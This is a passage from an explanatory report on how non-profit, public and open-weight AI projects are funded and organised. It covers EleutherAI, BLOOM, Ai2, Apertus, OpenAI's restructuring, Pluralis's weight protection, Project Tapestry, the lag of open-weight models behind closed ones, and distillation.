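Companies also benefit from what volunteers do in public. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site that students at Berkeley started in 2023, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from these comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. The site's operators disputed the paper's figures. They turned the project into a company that year.

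Environments may suit volunteers better than conversations do. People can write each one separately, run it on an ordinary computer and check that its scoring works, much as they contribute tests to EleutherAI's collection. Prime Intellect opened a public library of environments in August 2025 and used it to train INTELLECT-3 from an open-weight model by Z.ai. By Prime Intellect's measurements, INTELLECT-3 scored 88 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, compared with 82 per cent for Z.ai's finished version of that model. Public tasks can therefore match a company's, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

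### Where public projects are short of data

The Apertus project, which respects opt-outs and excludes restrictively licensed text, produced version 1.5 in October 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compared its 70-billion-parameter model with others before post-training. On multilingual tests it averaged 52.3 per cent, close to the 53.6 of Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On reasoning, mathematics and programming it averaged 58.3, far behind Qwen's 82.8. Ai2's Olmo 3, which is also fully open and less than half the size of Apertus, averaged 67.5 on the same tests, so openness does not explain the whole gap.

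Computing probably explains part of the remaining gap. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5, on more than six times as many tokens as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. But those tokens included a large amount of mathematics and code written by Alibaba's earlier models. Developers now add exercises and worked answers towards the end of pre-training, and Nezhurina and colleagues found that models trained on datasets with such material scored highest on MMLU. Open projects' data disadvantage in pre-training is therefore mostly in this manufactured material, and much less in ordinary web text.

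In post-training, reinforcement learning and training on preferred answers raised the larger Apertus model's average on 37 tests from 52.2 to 61.2 per cent. When allowed to reason at length, it still solved only 21.7 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model solved 78.8 per cent. Fully open projects can evidently get good enough data for competition mathematics, although some of that data is worked answers from stronger models.

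The companies' data is harder to replace where only an expert can judge the result. In September 2026, Mozilla compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The largest Elo gap on their shared tests was 92 points, on professional knowledge work graded by experts, which means an expert would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. Both models come from companies, and data may not be the only cause of the gap, but a public project has even less money to pay experts than Moonshot does.

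The data disadvantage is now greatest in post-training, especially for professional work and long tasks that use software tools. Volunteers can write some of those tasks, but buying 10,000 of them at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, about ten times the cost of renting the computing for Covenant-72B.

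## Funding and organising non-profit and public projects

Building a model requires money up front for chips, data and staff. A company that sells access to its model can use the revenue to help fund the next one, but a group that gives its model away needs a new gift or grant each time.

### Large fixed costs and almost free copies

The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it afterwards, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Ai2 spent 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s producing Olmo 3, its fully open model with 32 billion parameters. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and downloading it over a 100-megabit connection takes about an hour and a half.

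Suppose a company and a non-profit each spend $20 million training equally good models, and running either one costs $5 a month per user. The company keeps its weights private and charges $15, and 500,000 people subscribe:

500,000 × ($15 − $5) × 12 = $60 million a year

After recovering its $20 million, the company has $40 million left. If a competitive model costs 3.4 times as much the next year, following the trend described earlier, the company needs $68 million. Its customers have supplied more than half of that, and investors who have seen the sales may well supply the rest.

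The non-profit publishes its weights, so a hosting company that paid nothing for the training could offer the same model for $6 a month. The non-profit could try to charge $15, but competition pushes the price towards $5, so it recovers almost none of its $20 million and has to ask donors for $68 million. The public may still be better off, because the same 500,000 people save nearly $60 million a year and anyone can adapt the model, but the non-profit can't spend those savings.

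Real AI companies are in a weaker financial position than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that research costs are the main reason they aren't yet profitable. Investors cover the losses because they expect a share of later revenue, which a project that gives its model away cannot offer.

### EleutherAI's borrowed processors

Donated computing often comes from companies that sell computing. In 2019, three small groups built models like GPT-2, which OpenAI was releasing only in stages. Huang (2023), in *Open-source Language Models*, reports that Google sponsored the computing for all three, on budgets of $35,000 to $50,000. Google benefited from good publicity and from published code designed for its chips, which encouraged other researchers to use them. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who had never used such a chip, built one of the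 three models. It was much weaker than GPT-2, partly because OpenAI's paper left out details he needed.

The following year Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, which organised itself on the chat service Discord. Its volunteers first used processors that Google lends to researchers, but they needed more for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent them 96 Nvidia A100s. Black and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give a training time of 1,830 hours:

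96 × 1,830 ≈ 176,000 processor-hours

At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $350,000. Anyone could join the discussions, but a small group of regulars wrote most of the code and chose the design, much as in the software projects Raymond described.

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. On most of EleutherAI's tests it fell between Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and the full-sized version, which had almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B. Within six months, Meta and the BigScience project had both released models as large as GPT-3, so EleutherAI's original goal no longer mattered much. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff, funded by donors including the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face. It turned mainly to studying how models work. The Pythia models it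 made for that research had at most 12 billion parameters.

EleutherAI needed very little money to get this far. But a group that depends on borrowed processors can't plan a larger training run until a lender agrees to it, and the lender has no duty to provide more.

### BLOOM and its thousand researchers

BigScience had far more people, with over 1,200 researchers working in 30 groups for a year and a half, coordinated by Hugging Face. The French government gave the project time on a national supercomputer. Huang values that time at about $5 million, though other estimates of the computing cost of BLOOM, the project's language model, are nearer $3 million. The final training run used 384 A100 processors for three and a half months, or about a million processor-hours.

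A few people worked on BLOOM full time, while academics and company employees contributed when they could. One group leader told Huang that progress was slow because of a "collective action problem where no one felt ownership for the project". The organisers couldn't make volunteers finish what they had started, so they did much of the work themselves, and their workload grew with the number of participants.

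Volunteers were most useful for collecting data. They held local events to find good sources in their own languages, and the finished dataset covered 46 human languages. Even so, 38 per cent of it came from filtered Common Crawl pages.

Designing the model was harder to divide up. Companies had published so little about training at this scale that the team had to run its own experiments. One member told Huang that they had tried nearly everything to see what worked. The supercomputer's operators upgraded it partway through, and a single run couldn't use old and new processors together. The size of each block of processors therefore determined how much computing was available for experiments.

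The team also had bad luck with its timing. It began training BLOOM's 176 billion parameters in March 2022 on about 366 billion tokens, or roughly two tokens per parameter. Later that month, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which favours about 20. By that rule, the same computing would have been better spent on a model of about 57 billion parameters:

6 × (57 × 10^9) × (1.14 × 10^12) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

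BigScience could not start again, and its dataset held only about a third of the tokens needed to make the best use of the same computing power with a smaller model. Meta had also trained OPT-175B on too few tokens for its size, but in February 2023 it released a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

BLOOM came out in July 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022) ranked it below both OPT-175B and the original GPT-3 on English tasks. BLOOM was more distinctive in other languages, several of which had never had an open model of that size. BigScience members later fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and some moved on to a project for computer code, but the collaboration did not train a larger successor. Three of BLOOM's contributors, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, helped create the French company Mistral's first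 model in 2023.

### Ai2 and its donors

Ai2 avoids some of these problems by employing its researchers. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the institute in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in March 2026. Allen's company funded it at first, and then his estate did. Allen also left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and is now Ai2's main backer.

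Ai2 also has a five-year, $152 million award for open scientific models. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia supplied $77 million and the US National Science Foundation the rest. The award comes to about $30 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Ai2's paper on Olmo 3 puts the cost of the 56 days of computing at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. That pays for applying a recipe Ai2 had already worked out. By Ai2's estimate, exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. If it did so for Olmo 3, the total would have been:

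$2.75 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ $15 million

Ai2 argues that publishing its exploratory work makes each processor-hour more valuable, because other groups can build on the results without repeating the experiments. This is a strong argument for donors who want to support research in general. Publishing helps Ai2's own budget less, because the groups that save money don't have to share the savings with Ai2.

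Researchers chose the training data for Olmo 3 by testing sources individually and then running central tests on combined mixtures. Each test required more training. Employees could also miss deadlines. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the team had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 and was slow to respond to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first version came out that November.

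Olmo 3.1 Think performed well for its size. In Ai2's tests, it solved 78.1 per cent of the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, compared with 70.9 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.5 per cent and Qwen3 scored 67.3 per cent. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, had solved only 0.9 per cent of the AIME problems. An institute that can try again can improve in this way, though the new model also benefited from training methods that other developers had found in the meantime.

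Ai2 then lost much of the team. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi left because he wanted to work on the largest models. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and questioned whether donors' money was best spent trying to keep pace. By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff, including Farhadi, were working at Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Six of them were among the 30 people listed as core contributors to Olmo 3. Lambert, another of the 30, also left in 2026, though he plans to keep working on open models.

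GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports, citing people familiar with the situation, that the foundation was replacing its general yearly grant to Ai2 with money for specific proposals. These people expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation replied that it was still developing its own strategy and that Ai2's mission was unchanged.

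Ai2 still has money and computers. It switched on a new cluster in May, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead research on the models. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits to build an open climate model, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool*. Later that month Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which it kept small so that researchers can study how abilities develop during training. This work is useful and few companies would publish it, but it isn't meant to compete with the strongest models.

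### Apertus and public machines

Switzerland paid for Apertus through institutions it already funded. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre committed more than 10 million processor-hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and field-specific models. At $2 per processor-hour, that time would cost more than $20 million. The ETH Board, which oversees the country's federal technical universities, also contributed funding.

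Two of those universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project and staff it with their own researchers, engineers and students, who work alongside the supercomputing centre's engineers. These people already have employers and access to a supercomputer, so the project can continue after a release without assembling a new coalition.

The first version came out in September 2025 and was weak at tasks requiring long reasoning. In Ai2's tests, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.2 per cent on MMLU but only 0.1 per cent on AIME 2025. The Swiss team released version 1.5 in July 2026 and published its paper that October. The update added reasoning and support for longer and non-text inputs, as Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes. Version 1.5 scored far higher than the original on AIME but still well below Olmo 3.1. The team plans to keep releasing updates over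 the coming years, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026).

Apertus can be useful without matching the best models. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is introducing the model to translate official documents, some confidential. The canton needs a decent translator that it can run itself, and a stronger model on a foreign company's servers would not meet that need.

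The table compares the four projects. Training compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, for the largest model in each case.

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | February 2022 | July 2022 | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Main source of computing or money | cloud company | French government | philanthropy and grants | Swiss public institutions |
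| Processor-hours | 176,000 | about 1 million | up to 1.4 million | over 10 million, including other models |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Who made the decisions | core of volunteers | 30 working groups and organisers | institute staff | two universities and a computing centre |
| Afterwards | smaller research models | no larger successor | team members left for Microsoft | version 1.5 in July 2026 |

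Training Apertus took about 110 times as much computing as training GPT-NeoX-20B had three and a half years earlier. At fivefold growth a year, the computing used to train frontier models grew about 300-fold over the same period. Public projects have therefore fallen further behind, even though they have much more computing than before.

### Pay and second attempts

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a project of Olmo 3's size paid its 30 core contributors that much, the yearly cost would be:

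30 × $350,000 = $10.5 million

That is nearly four times the $2.75 million spent on the final 56 days of computing, and experienced researchers cost far more. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford such salaries, but they would probably be a small open project's largest expense. Volunteers and modestly paid staff are therefore very valuable to these projects, even though free labour would remove only part of the cost of a frontier model.

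High pay isn't essential to making a strong model. Epoch AI puts junior pay at the Chinese company DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000, and DeepSeek has come close to the frontier. Researchers also move to get more computing power. Farhadi's stated reason for leaving Ai2 was the kind of research he wanted to do, so matching Microsoft's salaries might not have kept him. Lambert admits that he nearly joined a company himself and doesn't blame those who do. He faults a system that gives scientists too little support for public work.

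When a team leaves, it takes knowledge that its published recipe doesn't contain. The code and data for Olmo 3 are still publicly available, but new staff have to learn which failures to expect and which results to trust. Detailed records help. Meta released OPT-175B with a 114-page logbook of hardware faults and sudden rises in the loss, and Huang considers such records an important way for other groups to gain know-how. But they become outdated as methods change. Lambert wrote in 2026 that fully open recipes for post-training were about as far behind the companies as they had ever been, and that the gap was growing.

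Paid staff and a reliable computer have made it easier for projects to train further models. Ai2 and the Swiss universities have both improved on their first models, while BigScience had one large training run and had to accept the result. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL drew a similar lesson from Apertus at the Paris planning meeting for another coalition. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, he advised building data and testing systems that would also serve the second and third models.

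### Why OpenAI stopped relying on donations

OpenAI began as a non-profit that intended to be open. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage researchers to publish and share any patents. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI's later account of its structure says it received about $130 million in donations.

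*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) describes how OpenAI's leaders tried in early 2017 to estimate the computing that AGI might require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a non-profit to raise. OpenAI published this account in response to a lawsuit from Musk, a co-founder and early donor, and chose which emails to include. But in one of them, from December 2018, Musk himself wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

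The following March, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. *OpenAI LP* (2019) explains that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed the money for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Staff were already expensive. The non-profit's tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever, its leading researcher, $1.9 million. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, nearly eight times as much as all the donations.

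Even the capped-profit structure became an obstacle to raising money as costs rose. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), the company said that investors providing as much as it now needed wanted ordinary shares. It proposed to end the non-profit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. It received a stake of about 26 per cent, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, about a thousand times what donors had given.

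OpenAI's move away from a purely non-profit structure clearly worked as a way to raise money. The founders decided on this before OpenAI had a popular product, so nobody knows how much a non-profit with ChatGPT could have raised in gifts. But OpenAI's later costs were so large that their judgement looks sound. Some of the founders also had a personal interest in a company that could issue shares.

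OpenAI became less open during the same years, though money was not the only reason. In January 2016 Sutskever had written to the other founders that it would make sense to share less of the science as they got closer to building AGI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. By 2020 it was offering GPT-3 only through an online service, which also gave it something to sell.

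### Weights that contributors cannot copy

Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, proposes paying the people who supply computers out of the model's revenue. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that the model must then be excludable, meaning people can use it only through the network that trained it. Otherwise a contributor could copy the weights, sell access at a lower price and share none of the revenue, like the hosting company in the earlier example.

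Pluralis gives each machine only some of the model's layers, but a contributor could collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under different names. To prevent this, the network keeps changing the weights so that parts copied at different times no longer work together.

A model with two weights shows how this works. One machine multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The machines then agree on a random number, say 3. The first multiplies its weight by 3 and the second divides its weight by 3:

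18 × 2/3 = 12

Later they do the same with 5:

90 × 2/15 = 12

The model's output never changes, but someone who copied the first weight after the first change and the second weight after the second change would get 18 × 2/15 = 2.4, which is useless. In a real model, the machines use large tables of random numbers in place of 3 and 5, and delete each table after use.

Long and colleagues estimate how much harder this makes theft. Suppose a model has seven parts and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of holding any given part at a given time. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to have collected everything after about 100 periods. With them, the estimated chance of getting a complete matching set in that time is:

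(100 − 2) × (3 × 0.01)^7 ≈ 2 × 10^−9

The estimate includes a factor of 3 because the attacker could match parts from neighbouring periods. It also assumes that no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines.

With the weights changed every 30 seconds, the method added only 1.6 per cent to training time and 3 per cent to the delay in answering users. Two small models, the larger with about a billion parameters, predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before. An attacker could still join mismatched parts and repair them with further training, but this took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train a model from scratch. That would deter a small group, but a rich competitor might still want to save up to 40 per cent on a billion-dollar model.

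Pluralis can publish the design, code and data, but its revenue depends on withholding the weights, which the Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release. Ticino runs Apertus privately, but users could not do the same with this model without the weights, and hobbyists could not make their own adapters for it. The technique also protects the model from contributors more than from whoever runs the network, because Pluralis kept its own copies of every part of Pluralis-8B.

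Sales would also depend on the model being better than the ones people can already download for free. A network whose model only matched last year's open-weight models would have few buyers, however well it protected the weights. It would therefore have to pay to train at least one strong model before earning any revenue.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, wants institutions and countries to share the cost of a model. It launched Project Tapestry in 2026 with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as chief science adviser. About 30 people met in Paris that May to plan it. Anthony Annunziata of IBM, one of the organisers, told them that their institutions already had significant data, computing power, talent and money, and that the hard part was organising them.

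Each Tapestry member would train a copy of a shared base model on its own data, which might include confidential records, and send back only the changes to the weights. A central team would review the changes and combine the good ones into the next base model. Members could also keep their own versions, adapted to their languages or laws. This arrangement should give members a reason to pay, because a health ministry that contributes medical data would get a base model better at medicine.

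Under the plan, maintainers would review contributions, keep a history of them and reverse any that caused trouble, as they do in open-source software. Reversing a change to a model's weights is much harder than removing a Linux patch, because all later training builds on the changed weights, and subtracting the change would not undo its effects on that training.

In the project's first experiments, reported in September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving their data. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, halving the number of times the sites combined their weights made the result about a third worse, even with the same total amount of training. DiLoCo's developers had found much smaller losses from infrequent exchanges, perhaps because their machines trained on more similar text. The Indian site had faster equipment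 than the Australian one, so it finished its data after receiving only a couple of updates from its partner. Uneven equipment could become a serious problem for a coalition meant to include both rich and poor countries.

Another test concerned cultural values, which were one of members' main reasons for adapting the model. Further training on local material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The Alliance published this failure prominently and made it one of its next research subjects.

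Tapestry still has the problem of free copies. The Alliance describes the base model as open, so a government that contributed nothing could download and adapt it. Contributors would still have more influence over what goes into the model, and their data might make the model more useful to them. If these benefits don't persuade them to pay, the Alliance could reserve the newest versions for members, but it would then give up some openness for money, as Pluralis does.

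The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It expects to attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than the summer of 2027, and only if it has secured enough computing, data and capital by then.

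## Companies that release their model weights

Moonshot and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States release the weights of models far stronger than any that a volunteer group or public institute has trained. Their models are only months behind the best closed ones, although the Chinese companies have much less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day a company published a model's weights with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1,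 the first closed model to score at least as high.

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo.

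| Model | Company | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases show no steady trend. The lag was longer in 2023, when Llama 2 was well behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to SemiAnalysis, open-weight models closed that gap only when Llama 3.1 came out a year later.

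Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The scores are uncertain, so they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open-weight model as level with a closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that ended in October 2025.

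Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models used a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so six months may be more accurate than four.

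Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, took the best closed model in each week and counted the weeks until an open-weight model equalled it. On the science questions of GPQA, the average lag fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 in early 2025. But this method can include only closed models that have already been matched, which may make recent lags look too short.

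Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers work harder at raising scores on public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't score them.

The lag varies by subject as well. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent, according to Mozilla.

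Mozilla also worked out what the lag means for long tasks. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The longest tasks that closed models complete half the time have doubled in length every 5.5 months, and Mozilla put open-weight models 4.4 months behind:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, an open-weight model should therefore handle one that takes about seven hours. The lag may not matter for shorter tasks.

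### Who trains them

All the models in Raschka's comparison come from companies that trained them on their own or rented clusters. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors in one cluster. The companies release the weights only after training is finished, and the models would be just as capable if the companies had kept them private. These releases are therefore good evidence of what companies choose to do with a finished model, but not of whether scattered contributors could make one.

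The models that companies release are also less open than earlier ones. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models whose developers disclosed their training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025.

The next table shows Epoch AI's estimate of each model's training compute and the model's score on Epoch's index. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

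| Model | Company | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | public | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | private | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | public | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | private | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | public | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
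| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | public | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same, but took roughly an eightieth of the computing to train. That was still about twelve times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet training runs described earlier. But the first version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, was far weaker than Kimi K2.5 despite using slightly more computing (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP).

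The size of the main training run therefore explains very little of the difference between Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the Swiss model, Apertus. Part of the difference comes from design, since Kimi K2.5 stores about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token, whereas Apertus uses all of its 70 billion. The rest probably comes from training data, post-training and the experiments Moonshot ran to work out its methods, which public projects have had the most trouble paying for.

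### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, as Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026. One can estimate how large a lag that ought to cause. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold saving each year. The computing used for frontier models also grows about fivefold a year. Together these make a year's progress worth about 14 times as much computing:

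5 × 2.8 = 14

A company with the same methods as the leaders and a tenth of their computing would then be about ten months behind:

log 10 ÷ log 14 ≈ 0.87 years

A four-month lag corresponds to only 2.4 times less computing (14^(4/12)), and a six-month lag to 3.7 times less. The followers apparently make up a factor of roughly three or four in some other way. This figure is rough because the two growth rates come from different periods and may not hold for every company.

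Epoch AI considers three ways to keep up with the leading companies: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Companies short of processors have good reason to invent methods that need fewer of them. DeepSeek compressed the data that a model stores about earlier tokens, so that long texts take less memory. It also simplified post-training by comparing a model's attempts at a task with one another, so it no longer needed a second model to estimate how well each attempt should have done. Moonshot said its design and training changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2. One change was to divide much of the model into 896 parts, called experts, and use only 16 of them on each token.

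The leaders can invent things too, with more processors for testing ideas, and they can read what DeepSeek publishes. Some inventions save more at larger scales, so they help the richest companies most. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and it doubts that companies with less computing power will invent faster. But cheap research does sometimes reach the frontier. Kimi K3 uses a relative of Gated DeltaNet, a method from late 2024 that academics did much to develop.

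Developers who copy an existing system can skip many of the experiments needed to find out what works. Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built its own program for the task. It scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design and used about half as much computing. DeepSeek-R1 came about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and Epoch AI guesses that R1 took a tenth as much compute to train.

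A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models meanwhile. Ideas and staff also move from followers to leaders, as well as the other way. Epoch AI therefore expects copying to help, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

### Distillation

The third way is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Originally, the smaller model learned to reproduce the probabilities that the larger one assigned to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal all those probabilities, so their rivals train on the model's text output instead.

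DeepSeek tried this with its own model, fine-tuning several smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on 800,000 examples produced largely with DeepSeek-R1. The examples were about 5,000 tokens each and totalled 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with pre-training. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the results. MATH, like AIME, is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

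| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these copies kept much of DeepSeek-R1's ability with 32 billion parameters, while the original has a total of 671 billion, about 21 times as many. The smallest copy did reasonably well on MATH but solved just over a third as many AIME problems as the original, and its GPQA score was not far above guessing.

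How much pre-training distillation saves also depends heavily on the test. Without distillation, a developer would need hundreds of times as much pre-training or more to reach the same MATH score, but only several times as much to reach the same GPQA score. Epoch AI estimates that the saving for general ability is also several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is that people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

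Companies behind the leaders may be training on the leaders' model outputs on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the models in the table. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that, if such claims are true, the companies that make closed models are paying much of the cost of open ones.

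Distillation has limits even for a company willing to ignore a rival's terms of use. The rival can reserve its best model for chosen customers. Like the cheap chatbots of 2023, distilled models often do worse on tests that differ from their training examples, especially at recalling facts. Models also normally have to be trained on long tasks by attempting them, so a company that distils a rival's model still needs the tasks and the processors for this training.

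Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, wrote in Interconnects in July 2026 that distillation could account for only a small part of Kimi K3, then third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. He thought Moonshot had simply become very good at building models. He inferred this from the model's quality, since Moonshot has not published the details that would settle the question. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most useful of the three methods but doubts that it can replace ten times the computing, which agrees with the rough calculation above.

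Lambert adds that Chinese companies had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their processors for training. This advantage may be disappearing. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 soon after its release. American companies are also building data centres on a scale that export controls prevent Chinese ones from matching, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies might also pull ahead because they can keep training a model on its users' reactions.

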